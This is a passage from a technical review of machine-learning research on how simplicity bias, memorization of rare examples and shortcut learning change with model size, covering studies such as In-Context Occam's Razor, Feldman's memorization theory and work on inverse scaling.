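A trained network can also be biased toward simple explanations of its prompt. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences built from three symbols and generated by two kinds of Markov chain. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the previous one, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the previous three. Any order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a network could use order-3 statistics for both.

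The trained networks did not. They predicted from pairs of symbols when given a sequence from a new order-1 chain, and used the longer patterns when given one from an order-3 chain. The same thing happened in linear regression when half of the input features had no effect on the answer. When there were so few examples that a solution using all the features and one using only the relevant half both fitted perfectly, the network's predictions were closer to those of the simpler solution.

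Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a long sequence *X* of *T* symbols, an alphabet of *V* symbols and a chain of order *s*,

log *p*(*X* | *s*) ≈ best fit − ½ *V*^*s* (*V* − 1) log *T*.

With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154 nats, so the order-3 explanation must fit at least 137 nats better to be preferred. When the sequence comes from an order-3 chain, that explanation's advantage in fit grows in proportion to *T* while the penalty grows only with log *T*, so it is preferred once the prompt is long enough.

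The size of the transformer doesn't appear in this formula. An ideal predictor has the same penalty however many parameters implement it, so making a network larger should only bring it closer to the ideal. The experiments with model size fit this. Among six-layer transformers, one with an embedding dimension of 30 learned the order-1 statistics but not the order-3 ones. All the larger models learned both, and they generally needed less training as size increased. The larger models thus still preferred simple explanations but could also use complex ones. The experiment didn't measure whether the preference got stronger with size.

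This preference also comes from the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on order-3 chains, it used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences, apparently because it had never learned that simpler chains were possible. The preference is therefore poor evidence for the kind of built-in bias toward simple functions that the random-weights experiments measure.

They also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. In some prompts, every example fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of three particular bits). On a final string where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule. But the test covered only one model, with 50 prompts for each comparison, so it can't show a trend with size.

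### Next-token training as a form of compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, give a general reason why sequence models should prefer simple explanations of their prompts. They start from the coding method that Lovering and colleagues used to measure how easily a network learns a feature, with each item encoded by a model that has learned from the earlier ones. The total length of the message is

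Σ −log₂ *p*(next item | all earlier items).

Apart from the choice of units, this is also the loss that next-token training minimizes. The total is short only if the model begins making accurate predictions after a few items, and a simple rule takes fewer examples to identify than a complicated one. Training a network to predict the next item across many datasets therefore rewards finding rules that are both accurate and simple.

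To test this, the researchers trained a second set of networks to reproduce the labels of examples already in the prompt, an objective that rewards a good fit but not a simple rule. Given 15 noisy points, these networks inferred needlessly wiggly curves with large high-order terms, while the ordinary networks inferred smoother curves closer to the truth. With long prompts, both kinds of network predicted equally well, because having so much data makes overfitting unlikely.

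Small and large models have the same objective, so the theory predicts a preference for simplicity at every size, but not that the preference grows with size. Large models also don't always succeed. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples from Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code from partial feedback. GPT-4 predicted the feedback worse than a much smaller network trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that used only how often each answer had appeared. GPT-4 did find the simple rule in Deora's test, but that rule was to copy a bit, which is a far more familiar kind of rule than Mastermind's.

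### Why the results are hard to compare

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* provides the closest evidence for the opposite trend. It finds that larger forecasting models more strongly favor the simple continuation of a series. Each series begins with a straight line or a single wave, and the complex continuation adds more waves, whose frequency, height and timing take a known number of bits to specify. The largest model's preference stood out when the complex continuation took moderately more bits than the simple one. With no difference in bits, no model has a preference, and with a very large difference, every model favors the simple continuation almost every time.

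| Study | What the network chooses between | Which option fits better | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Strategies to learn in training | The complex one | Wider networks choose the complex one more |
| Deora and colleagues | Explanations of a prompt | Neither, when the prompt has a simple source | The simple one wins at every size |
| *Understanding the Implicit Biases* | Continuations of a series | The simple one, if the pattern holds | The largest model chooses the simple one most |

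Staying simple reduces accuracy only in Wurgaft's networks. The volume argument for larger networks concerns solutions that fit the training data equally well. Training could therefore lead a wide network to the simplest of several perfect fits, but still favor a solution with a longer description whenever it lowers the loss. Marty and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff between complexity and fit in their compression account of shortcuts, but there it is driven by the amount of data.

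The forecasting test and the GPT-3 experiment with number sequences examine the predictions of trained models, so they can't distinguish a bias from a learned skill. Wurgaft's test examines which strategy training produces, but its networks are tiny, with a hidden size of 64 and one attention head per layer. A trend among them may not continue in models with billions of parameters.

### What would settle it in a large model

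Huang and colleagues' method of planting invented tasks in ordinary pretraining text could provide a decisive test. Researchers would train models of several widths, up to tens of billions of parameters, with the same depth and the same text. The planted examples would fit two rules, one much shorter than the other, and the test would have three parts:

1. In one version, both rules fit every example. The researchers test the trained models on inputs where the rules disagree, and plot how often each model follows the short rule against the gap in description length.
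2. In another version, some examples fit only the long rule. The researchers find out how many such exceptions it takes before each model adopts that rule.
3. Separate copies of each model learn each rule on its own. This measures how hard the rules are for a model of that size, which a compressed Python file can't do.

If larger models followed the short rule more often when both rules fit, and needed more exceptions before they abandoned it, Huh and colleagues would be right. If they followed it less often and needed fewer exceptions, even where the long rule was no easier for them to learn than for small models, that would confirm Wurgaft's reading of β. If the differences disappeared once the researchers measured complexity by how hard each model finds a rule to learn, rather than by file size, width would make complex rules easier to learn without changing the preference for easily learned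 rules. Larger models might also follow the short rule more often when both fit but abandon it after fewer exceptions. Huh and colleagues would then be right about which rule models choose when both fit, and Wurgaft about how soon they abandon the short one.

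## How memorization of rare examples grows with model size

A network can follow a short rule and still get the exceptions right, but it has to memorize any exception that fits no wider pattern in the training data. Larger language models generally memorize more of their training data. This may be evidence against a growing preference for simple functions, depending on why networks memorize and how researchers measure memorization.

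### Why accurate predictions can require memorization

Feldman measures memorization by how much more often networks label an example correctly when it is in their training data. Suppose 95 of 100 networks trained with an odd photograph of a heron label it correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph's memorization value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a typical photograph of a heron, the counts might be 99 and 98, which gives a value of 0.01.

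Feldman's theory treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species seen from one angle. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation, and often can't predict a subpopulation's label without having seen an example from it. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Memorizing the label of such an example will probably help on new data if its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/*n*, but is almost useless if the subpopulation is much rarer.

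Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 examples. Half of all data come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 50,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. On average, about 184 of the more common subpopulations and 495 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once in training. The 184 make up 18.4% of new data, while the 495 make up only 0.5%. The learner can't tell which of these single examples come from the more common subpopulations, so it has to memorize all 679 labels to be sure of getting the 18.4% right.

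The theorem puts a price on each of these examples that the learner fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. In the invented example, τ is about 0.00028. Feldman also calculates a more realistic case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which a subpopulation's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

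If few subpopulations had frequencies near 1/*n*, memorizing one-off examples would barely improve accuracy. A learner should memorize the label of a one-off example whenever that label is more likely to be right than any other, so it will also memorize some wrong labels. Feldman concludes that compressing a model or training it to protect privacy lowers accuracy most on rare groups, because both limit memorization. A network with too few parameters should have the same problem.

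### Tests on images and text

Measuring memorization by this definition would take millions of training runs, because each example has to be left out in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang reduced this to a few thousand. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it.

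On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The theory also predicts that a memorized image should mainly help with test images of the same rare kind. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of them, only one training image had an effect this large.

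When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Some pairs were near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. Near-duplicates dominated among the pairs with the largest effects, but more than 80% of the effects they found were smaller than that.

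Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern in text, using an estimate of memorization that takes less compute. In a dataset of film reviews, 23% of the phrases in the average negative review were positive. The share was 36% in the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. On this task and two others, removing the most memorized examples hurt test accuracy more than removing random ones.

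These studies support the link between memorization and rare examples, but they don't test the effect of size. Feldman and Zhang did compare several image networks. They found that the networks memorized similar examples, and that the differences seemed to correlate with the networks' accuracy.

### Capacity and the amount of data

Early work on model size measured extractable memorization, which is when a model reproduces training text word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger GPT-Neo models reproduced more training text, as did models given longer prompts, and that text was reproduced more often if it appeared more often in the training data. Extractable memorization differs from Feldman's measure. A passage that appears 100 times is easy to reproduce, but removing one copy would hardly change the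 model, so each copy has a memorization value near zero under Feldman's measure.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text using that model. The researchers compared each trained model with a reference model that had learned the general patterns of the data. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it.

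They first trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. Models memorized small datasets completely, but with larger ones the amount they memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 sequences. If it trains on 100,000, it can keep only 36 bits of each on average. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

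Models trained on real text memorized more per example as their number of parameters rose and less as the training set grew. They began to do better on new text only once the dataset contained more information than they could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

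Memorization therefore depends on the ratio of capacity to data. Morris and colleagues tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. They trained models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, and gave the larger one about 12.6 times as much data, in proportion to its size. The attacker scored 53.4% on the smaller model and 54.6% on the larger one. Random guessing would score 50%.

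By this measure, a larger model memorizes more per example only if its training data don't grow as fast as the model. In compute-optimal training, with 20 tokens per parameter, capacity stays at about 0.18 bits per token at every model size. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a capacity of only about 0.002 bits per token. These are averages, so a model can still store a few passages completely, especially if they appear many times.

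### Recitation across model families

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from six families with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Within families, the share of memorized sequences rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

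The differences between families were much larger, up to a hundredfold. StarCoder, a family trained on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the sequences, while the first OLMo models reproduced the fewest. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to its larger training set. Comparing a small StarCoder model with a large OLMo model would therefore wrongly suggest that memorization falls with size.

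Ordinary prose also made up more of what larger models memorized. In Pythia, its share rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, though most of the memorized text was highly structured, such as code. In OpenLLaMA, it rose from 21.9% at 3 billion parameters to 28.1% at 13 billion. Within a family, larger models memorized sequences with rarer tokens on average. Chen and colleagues interpret this as larger models having a lower frequency threshold for memorization, though some rare sequences are memorized at every size and some common ones are not.

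### Fewer repetitions in larger models

Larger models seem to need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage, and capacity doesn't explain why. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from old books. They repeated some of the book passages between 1 and 128 times. The smallest model began to recite substantial amounts of text at about 64 repetitions, the middle one at 32 and the largest at 16.

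The table shows how well two of the models continued the passages. Overlap is the share of the true continuation that the model reproduced in the right order, and unrelated texts score about 0.18. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the true continuation a higher probability.

| Times seen | Overlap, 1 billion | Overlap, 8 billion | Perplexity, 1 billion | Perplexity, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
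| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

After eight repetitions, neither model could recite much, but perplexity had fallen by about half in the smaller model and by almost four-fifths in the larger one, so measuring recitation misses much of what a model has learned about a passage. Recitation also depends heavily on where the passage appeared in the model's input during training. When Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the passages, neither model could recite them even after 128 repetitions, although the larger model's perplexity on them was only 3.6.

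The 8-billion-parameter model had a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay than the other two. Both settings are more likely to reduce memorization than increase it, so they probably don't explain why this model needed fewer repetitions. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three repetitions, but three model sizes are too few to establish this.

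Larger models memorize text faster, but not only because they understand language better and have less left to learn. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) showed this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. The frequency of each sequence was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common appeared a tenth as often as the most common.

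The number of sequences a model memorized was proportional to its number of parameters. Capacity was 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter, less than Morris and colleagues found, perhaps because the researchers counted only sequences that a model predicted with at least 90% accuracy. Larger models also memorized sequences of a given rank earlier in training, even though the sequences contained no language to understand.

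Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to be memorized. In 12-layer models, the number needed for a sequence of rank *k* fell roughly as *k*^−0.7, so a sequence ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many. It still took about twice as long to memorize, because its presentations were ten times further apart.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to models getting better at memorizing as they train, which they call meta-memorization, and reaching the rare sequences later. When they replaced every sequence with a new one partway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

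The exponent was about the same at every size, but the trend extended to rarer sequences in larger models. As with the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, larger models can learn more, with no sign that their biases change. But Nguyen's models were small and trained on meaningless data with one fixed learning rate, and the largest did not train successfully.

### Common text that looks memorized

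A model can sometimes recite a passage without having memorized it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of completing "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", a common placeholder name. They split each passage into a beginning *p* and an ending *s*, and calculate

P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*),

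where P(*s*) is the average probability that the model gives the ending after randomly chosen beginnings. Suppose a model gives an ending a probability of 20% after the right beginning. If the average is 5%, the ratio is 4 and the ending is simply common. If the average is 0.001%, the ratio is 20,000 and the model has probably memorized the link between the two parts.

They applied this to OPT models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models of 3 to 13 billion. As the models grew, more passages passed the usual test for extractable memorization, and more also had a high ratio, but the share of extractable passages with a high ratio generally fell. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that count as memorized under earlier methods failed the stricter test. Even among passages that appear only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

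As models grow, they can memorize more passages even while memorization accounts for a smaller share of the passages they can complete. For example, if a small model can complete 100 passages, 60 of them from memory, and a large one can complete 300, 120 of them from memory, memorization has doubled but its share has fallen from 60% to 40%. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on large datasets without duplicates could complete new text about as often as training text.

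The falling share is less certain than the rising count. The cutoff for a high ratio differs for each model, and smaller models tend to have lower ratios for reasons unrelated to memorization. Tiwari and colleagues also compared the ratio with the results of retraining without each passage, as in Feldman's definition, and found a correlation of 0.71, but they tested only 50 passages and a small GPT-2 model.

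### How the learning rate can reverse the trend

Developers often train larger models with lower learning rates, and this alone can change which model seems to memorize more. In *TRAP* (2026), Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on student essays that contained names, email addresses and other personal details. They tested how well an attacker could tell details in the training essays from those in other essays. They stopped training each model when its loss on held-out data was lowest.

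At each of three learning rates, the billion-parameter model memorized more than the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. But when the researchers trained the two smaller models at 10⁻⁴ and the largest at 10⁻⁵, the largest memorized less than the smallest. The lower learning rate caused the reversal, so someone comparing only these three runs would wrongly conclude that larger models are safer.

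On essays and medical cases, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models trained at higher learning rates memorized more even at the same training loss, so the effect isn't just that of more training. They suggest that a larger step stores more of each example's details at once, but they did not test this.

Model size had no consistent effect on memorization when training stopped at the lowest held-out loss. Memorization rose with size on the medical cases, most clearly when there were only 20 of them, but barely changed on a synthetic task about job applicants. These results are about fine-tuning, so they don't overturn the trends in pretraining, but they do mean that comparisons between sizes should report the learning rate and when training stopped.

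### Memorized exceptions and simple rules

Memorizing exceptions can be part of the shortest description of a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples split evenly between two classes, and a rule that takes 500 bits to describe gets 9,700 of them right. Identifying the 300 exceptions takes about 1,900 more bits, for a total of about 2,400, compared with 10,000 bits to list every label. A learner that must fit every example and prefers short descriptions will therefore use the rule and memorize the exceptions.

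A learner that doesn't have to fit every example might leave out some exceptions, since each takes six or seven bits here. If a larger model memorizes more exceptions, its complexity penalty may be weaker, or it may just have more capacity, as Huang's wider networks did.

Several experiments suggest that networks combine rules with memorized exceptions. In the synthetic task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to produce a number calculated from details in each applicant's file, using the same files with five rules of increasing difficulty. Models learned the easiest rule well enough to apply it to at least some new applicants, and had memorized almost none of its numbers when held-out loss was lowest. They never learned the other four rules, and memorized more of the numbers those rules gave.

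Another experiment mixed a learnable task with 20 examples whose answers were random four-digit numbers. The models memorized these examples far more strongly when they made up 1% of the training data than when the models trained on them alone. Learning the general pattern increased memorization of the examples outside it because the models kept improving at the common task for several more passes through the data, and they saw the random numbers again on each pass.

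Zheng and Jiang found that the parts of a film review that need the most memorization tend to be words that usually go with the opposite label, such as praise in a negative review. A model would have little need to memorize such a review unless it already relied on a simple link between positive words and positive reviews. Memorization here is a sign that the model uses an easy feature, as it was on Waterbirds.

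It is less clear whether networks store rules and exceptions separately. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the random sequences, the model forgot the old ones. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, the model could again predict the old sequences better than chance. This suggests that the MLP stores individual sequences, while attention performs a more general function that carries over to new ones.

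In image networks, the separation between memorization and general features is harder to see. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, using features from a network trained on all the data. Just 38 training images then had memorization values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization must therefore happen in the earlier layers, which also compute the general features.

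Those 18,099 images are more than a third of the training set, which is a lot of exceptions to one simple rule. The network may instead use many rules of different complexity, some of which apply to only a few images. Removing the training images in the high-influence pairs mostly affected predictions on similar test images, so these memorized examples had little effect on the network's other predictions. But that doesn't show that those other predictions are simple, or that they get simpler as networks grow. To test this, researchers could train networks of several sizes on the same data, set aside the examples each one memorizes, and measure the complexity of its predictions on the others.

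## Tasks on which larger models follow shortcuts more

When pretrained models are fine-tuned on labeled data, larger models mostly rely less on shortcuts than smaller ones. The trend can reverse when the shortcut is in the prompt or other material that comes with a question. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for performance that gets worse as models get larger.

### Trigger words in the prompt

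Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts with four labeled examples. In a prompt for classifying reviews, for instance, "movie" might appear at the end of every positive example and no negative one. A model can then predict the labels from what the reviews mean or from the added word. To find out which it used, the researchers added the word to test reviews with the opposite label and measured how far accuracy fell. They also tried a neutral sentence, "This is a shortcut." These are averages over four datasets for OPT, a family of open language models:

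| OPT model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more. For OPT, the evidence comes mostly from the largest model's response to a single misleading word. A misleading sentence had about the same average effect at every size, and on product reviews it lowered the largest model's accuracy the least. Higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain why the word affected the largest model more, because on one set of film reviews that model got 75% right with the word present, compared with 84% for the smallest.

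The trigger word lowered accuracy by 33.7 points in the larger GPT-2 model and by 1.0 point in the smaller one. But the smaller model scored close to 50% even without triggers, so it had hardly learned the task from the prompt.

Another result in the paper is hard to explain by a preference for simple rules. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in all four examples with the target label. A learner that favors the simplest rule that fits the prompt should be affected more by the trigger in all four, because only then does the trigger's presence or absence predict all eight labels.

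### Word overlap and step-by-step reasoning

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested three sizes of Llama 2 chat models on HANS and several altered versions of MultiNLI. They varied the prompt, with or without three worked examples and with or without a request to reason step by step. This is the average accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer:

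| Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.3% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Three examples | 56.0% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| Question only, step by step | 40.7% | 57.7% | 46.6% |
| Three examples, step by step | 38.2% | 40.3% | 52.9% |

The second row shows steep inverse scaling. With three examples, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "entailment" for almost every HANS pair. It scored 57.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where a constant answer would score about 33%, so the overlapping words in the HANS pairs probably caused the error. The smallest model's higher score on HANS doesn't mean that it understood the sentences better, since it scored only 40.2% on the ordinary pairs.

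Yuan and colleagues also report inverse scaling for prompts without examples, but on these HANS pairs the largest model did best and the middle-sized model did worst. When asked to reason step by step, the largest model did best on most test sets. But when the step-by-step prompts included no worked examples, it did worse than the 13-billion-parameter model on all three sets of HANS exceptions.

The worked examples were three random MultiNLI pairs, which could hardly teach a model the overlap rule, so they probably brought out a tendency it already had. Size alone did not determine the result, because Mistral-7B, from another developer, averaged 63.5% on the exceptions with the same kind of prompt.

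### An easier task inside the real one

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents the winning entries in a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It attributes some of these results to a distractor task, which resembles the real task but is easier. A small model can do neither task, so it answers at random. A larger model can do only the distractor task, so it confidently gives wrong answers. A still larger model may be able to do the real task, and performance recovers.

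One of the tasks, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt in which every example is either a good bet that wins or a bad bet that loses. A model can therefore get the examples right either by calculating the expected value or by just looking at the outcome. If a player wins a bet that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, it was still a bad bet, but a model that judges by the outcome will say it was worth taking.

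*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) suggests that medium-sized models judge a bet by its outcome, while larger ones analyze the bet itself. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were almost perfect on this task. This kind of inverse scaling can therefore be a stage that models pass through as they improve.

### Famous wrong answers

Models can also learn a shortcut in pretraining that does harm only when the prompt offers a tempting option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure each answer's popularity. In the version meant to be hardest, all three wrong answers were more popular than the right one.

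Abdallah and colleagues measured the bias toward popular options by the rank correlation between whether a model's answer was right and how popular the chosen option was. A value near −1 means the popular choices were the wrong ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion, but the correlation only changed from −0.895 to −0.845. The correlation was between −0.52 and −0.65 for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and −0.41 for o1-mini, a reasoning model. They conclude that the bias persists as models grow.

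The correlation is a poor measure of bias, however, because every wrong answer in this version is more popular than the right one. If the four options had the same four popularity levels in every question, a model guessing at random would get a correlation of about −0.77.

Accuracy is more informative. The 22 open models averaged 43.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, and 43.3% when all were less popular. Abdallah and colleagues point out that about 16% of all answers changed from wrong in the first version to right in the second. But average accuracy barely changed, so about 17% must have changed from right to wrong. They suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out.

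The leading closed models did lose accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the wrong options were less popular and 58.7% when they were more popular, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. The clearest sign of a popularity effect is in some of the strongest models. These models differ from the open ones in much more than size, so the drops aren't evidence that size causes the effect.

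### Dependence on supplied documents

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short texts, which supported the correct answer in one condition and were about a different subject in another. A model can use supporting texts as a shortcut by copying the answer from them without learning the subject.

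The researchers then tested every model with texts that supported the right answer and with texts that supported a wrong one. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model depends on the texts:

| Qwen3 model | Difference after training with unrelated texts | Difference after training with supporting texts | Accuracy with misleading texts after training with supporting texts |
|---|---|---|---|
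| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.1 points | 64.9 points | 8.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 36.3 points | 61.9 points | 17.7% |
| 4 billion | 42.2 points | 65.5 points | 22.3% |
| 8 billion | 42.6 points | 66.2 points | 23.5% |
| 14 billion | 43.3 points | 61.3 points | 28.5% |

Training with supporting texts made all five models depend more on the texts than training with unrelated ones did. The increase shrank with model size, from 42.8 points to 18.0, but only because the larger models already depended more on the texts after training with unrelated ones. After training with supporting texts, all five were about equally dependent. The smallest model's low dependence after training with unrelated texts partly reflects a lack of skill, since it then scored only 47.7% even when the texts supported the right answer.

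In a separate experiment, larger models depended more on the examples in their prompts for some tasks. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 0.3, 1.5 and 7.5 million parameters from scratch on simple rules, such as flipping every bit in a string, with worked examples in each prompt. They then tested the models with examples that followed a wrong rule. For operations on bits and letters, training with more examples made the models follow the wrong rule more, and this effect was stronger in the larger models. For digit arithmetic and a simple cipher, there was little change.

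The researchers attribute the difference to simplicity. On the first two tasks, training gradients were smaller when the prompts had more examples, which they interpret as a sign that following the examples was the simpler solution. If so, larger models tended more toward the simpler solution. But gradient size is an indirect measure of complexity, and the larger models were also trained with lower learning rates and fewer, larger batches.

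### Misleading cues in images

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests 15 models that handle both images and text on 124 shortcuts, such as taking an umbrella as a sign of rain on a sunny day. The shortcuts came from GPT-4o's errors on existing benchmarks. People checked which errors a misleading cue could explain, and the researchers then generated images with and without each cue. They kept the cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

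No model scored above 37.9% on the 124 original images, where guessing would give 40.7%. This is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers chose the images for having fooled a strong model. Comparisons within a family say more about size:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
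| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both sets with misleading cues. On the original images, however, it got only eight more wrong, and the larger Qwen did slightly better than the smaller Qwen. So there is no consistent trend, and no sign that making these models several times larger solves the problem.

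Asking the smaller Llama and Qwen models to reason step by step hardly helped, but telling them to look out for misleading features raised their accuracy on the original images to 50% or slightly more. Evidently, they could use the right evidence in some of these images without further training.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) also finds no clear trend with size. It tested Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The tests were for habits that came from coincidences in those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three models had the habits, and the smallest had them most consistently.

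### Learning ability or a preference for simplicity

The main reply to the evidence from prompts is that larger models are better at picking up any pattern in a prompt, useful or not. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this by flipping the labels in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. Large models followed the flipped labels, and their accuracy on the true labels fell well below 50%. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that small models given flipped examples produced the flipped label only about half the time, no more often than by guessing.

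The flipped rule is no simpler than the usual one and contradicts what the models learned in pretraining, so following it takes an ability to learn from the prompt, not a preference for simplicity. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same idea to explain why larger models are more susceptible to shortcuts in prompts.

This explains Tang's results well, but not all the others. Yuan's examples contained no planted pattern, and a preference for famous names comes from pretraining. Larger models also don't follow everything in a prompt more closely. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes in two families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The largest were twice as likely as the smallest to copy irrelevant words from the prompt, but four times as resistant to false claims in it. Pythia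 models of all sizes were trained on the same text, so more data can't be the reason, at least in that family.

Researchers could distinguish learning ability from a preference for simplicity by running the test with two planted rules in prompts instead of pretraining text. They would measure how well models of several sizes learn the trigger word and the meaning of the text separately, and which one the models follow when both predict the label. Another set of prompts would replace the trigger word with a more complicated pattern, such as whether the review has an even number of words.

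If larger models followed the trigger word more only because they learned every pattern better, they should also follow the complicated pattern more. A simplicity bias that grew with model size would instead make larger models follow the trigger word more often even after controlling for how well each model had learned each pattern on its own.

None of these studies ran the whole experiment. Tang and colleagues gave models of several sizes prompts in which the trigger and the meaning both predict the label, but did not measure how well each model learned the trigger alone. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models the same kind of prompt. When sentiment and punctuation predicted the labels equally well, the models strongly preferred sentiment, although a punctuation rule would be a far shorter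 program.

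## Whether fine-tuning undoes robustness gained in pretraining

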